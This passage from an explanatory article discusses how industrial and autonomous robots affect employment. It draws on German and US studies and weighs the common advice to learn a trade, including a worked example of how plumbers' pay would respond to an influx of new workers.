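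Service work doesn't always absorb the people whom machines displace. Service jobs grew in areas that adopted many computers, but shops and personal services lost jobs in the areas most exposed to robots, such as car-making towns. One possible reason is that the areas with computers also attracted highly paid workers, who bought more services, while the car-making towns had fewer new customers to replace the old ones.

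### How far this carries over to autonomous robots

Autonomous robots have no comparable record yet. Humanoids are "mostly still performing", in Alexander's words, while wheeled robots, arms and software do most of the automating. Agility Robotics says it has more than $300 million in orders for its humanoid over several years, which is too little to affect national employment.

The lessons of the factory studies should still apply to autonomous robots. Companies that adopt these robots will probably grow at the expense of rivals, and the effect on an area will depend on whether its other employers are hiring. But the effect could be much larger or smaller than the factory studies found.

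The main reason not to assume that the German result will repeat itself is that displaced workers may have fewer places to go. Young Germans who would once have worked in factories found jobs in services because industrial robots could not do that work. Robots that can clean offices or patrol buildings could do some of the business-service work that made up for the factory jobs lost in Germany.

Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about two-thirds of the cost of an industrial robot went to local specialists who installed, programmed and maintained it. A robot that learns a new job from a software update would need fewer of these specialists. But it would also be cheaper to use, and larger savings raise demand for the work that people still do.

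The effect on workers also depends on how fast robots spread. The United States took 14 years to add one robot per thousand workers, which gave companies time to adjust by hiring fewer young people instead of dismissing older ones. If robots spread several times faster, retirement would not shrink the workforce quickly enough, and more people would have to change jobs mid-career.

### Should people learn a trade?

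In 2025 and 2026, common career advice was to become a plumber or an electrician, because AI would take over office work first. The advice has a sound basis, since today's robots can do little general repair work, even in controlled settings, and a plumber works in a different cramped space every day.

"Skilled trades" is too broad a category, though, because it includes welders and machinists, who were among the workers who lost most from industrial robots. A welder who repairs pipes on building sites is much harder to replace than one who welds the same bracket all day in a factory. Where people work and how much their tasks vary are therefore a better guide to how easily robots can replace them than the name of their trade.

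In the German regions more exposed to industrial robots, young people turned away from vocational training and towards university, the reverse of what this advice recommends. That was sensible when machines were replacing factory workers and helping engineers and managers. But the technology changed within a generation, and today's advice could also go out of date.

An apprentice who starts now might work for more than 40 years. If robots keep learning to do about 2% of the remaining physical work each year, as Anthropic estimates they have so far, then in 40 years they will be able to do about 55% of the physical work they can't do today. For much of that work, using robots would still cost more than employing people. At that pace, many trades would last for most of a career, but recent progress in robotics has been fast enough to make the 2% figure doubtful.

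Workers could face competition from other people sooner than from robots. For example, the number of plumbers might rise by 20% while customers' incomes and needs stay the same. If prices move in line with plumbers' pay and everyone works the same hours, pay has to fall until customers buy 20% more plumbing. Pay would fall by about 17% if a 1% price cut increases sales by about 1%, and by about 31% if sales respond half as strongly. The weaker response is plausible for plumbing because few people would buy a second boiler just because boilers got cheaper.

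Many more people work in offices than in plumbing, so a small share of office workers moving into plumbing could increase the number of plumbers by 20%. Long apprenticeships and licensing rules would slow this move and keep out some of the displaced office workers whom the advice is meant to help.

Rising enrolment in trade courses would show that people believe the advice to learn a trade, but not that the advice is good. Pay that keeps rising after the new trainees qualify would be better evidence, because high pay before then may only mean that too few people trained ten years earlier.

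Tradespeople also depend on their customers' incomes. Construction jobs fell in the parts of the US most exposed to robots, even though robots weren't doing the building. If AI reduced office workers' pay, those workers would put off new kitchens and bathrooms, and builders would lose work that machines couldn't do.

Language models could affect the trades more directly by helping with diagnosis. An inexperienced person with a phone might be able to find a fault that once took years of practice to recognise. Someone would still have to do the repair by hand, but more people could do the job, and experienced tradespeople could lose some of the extra pay they get for their judgement.
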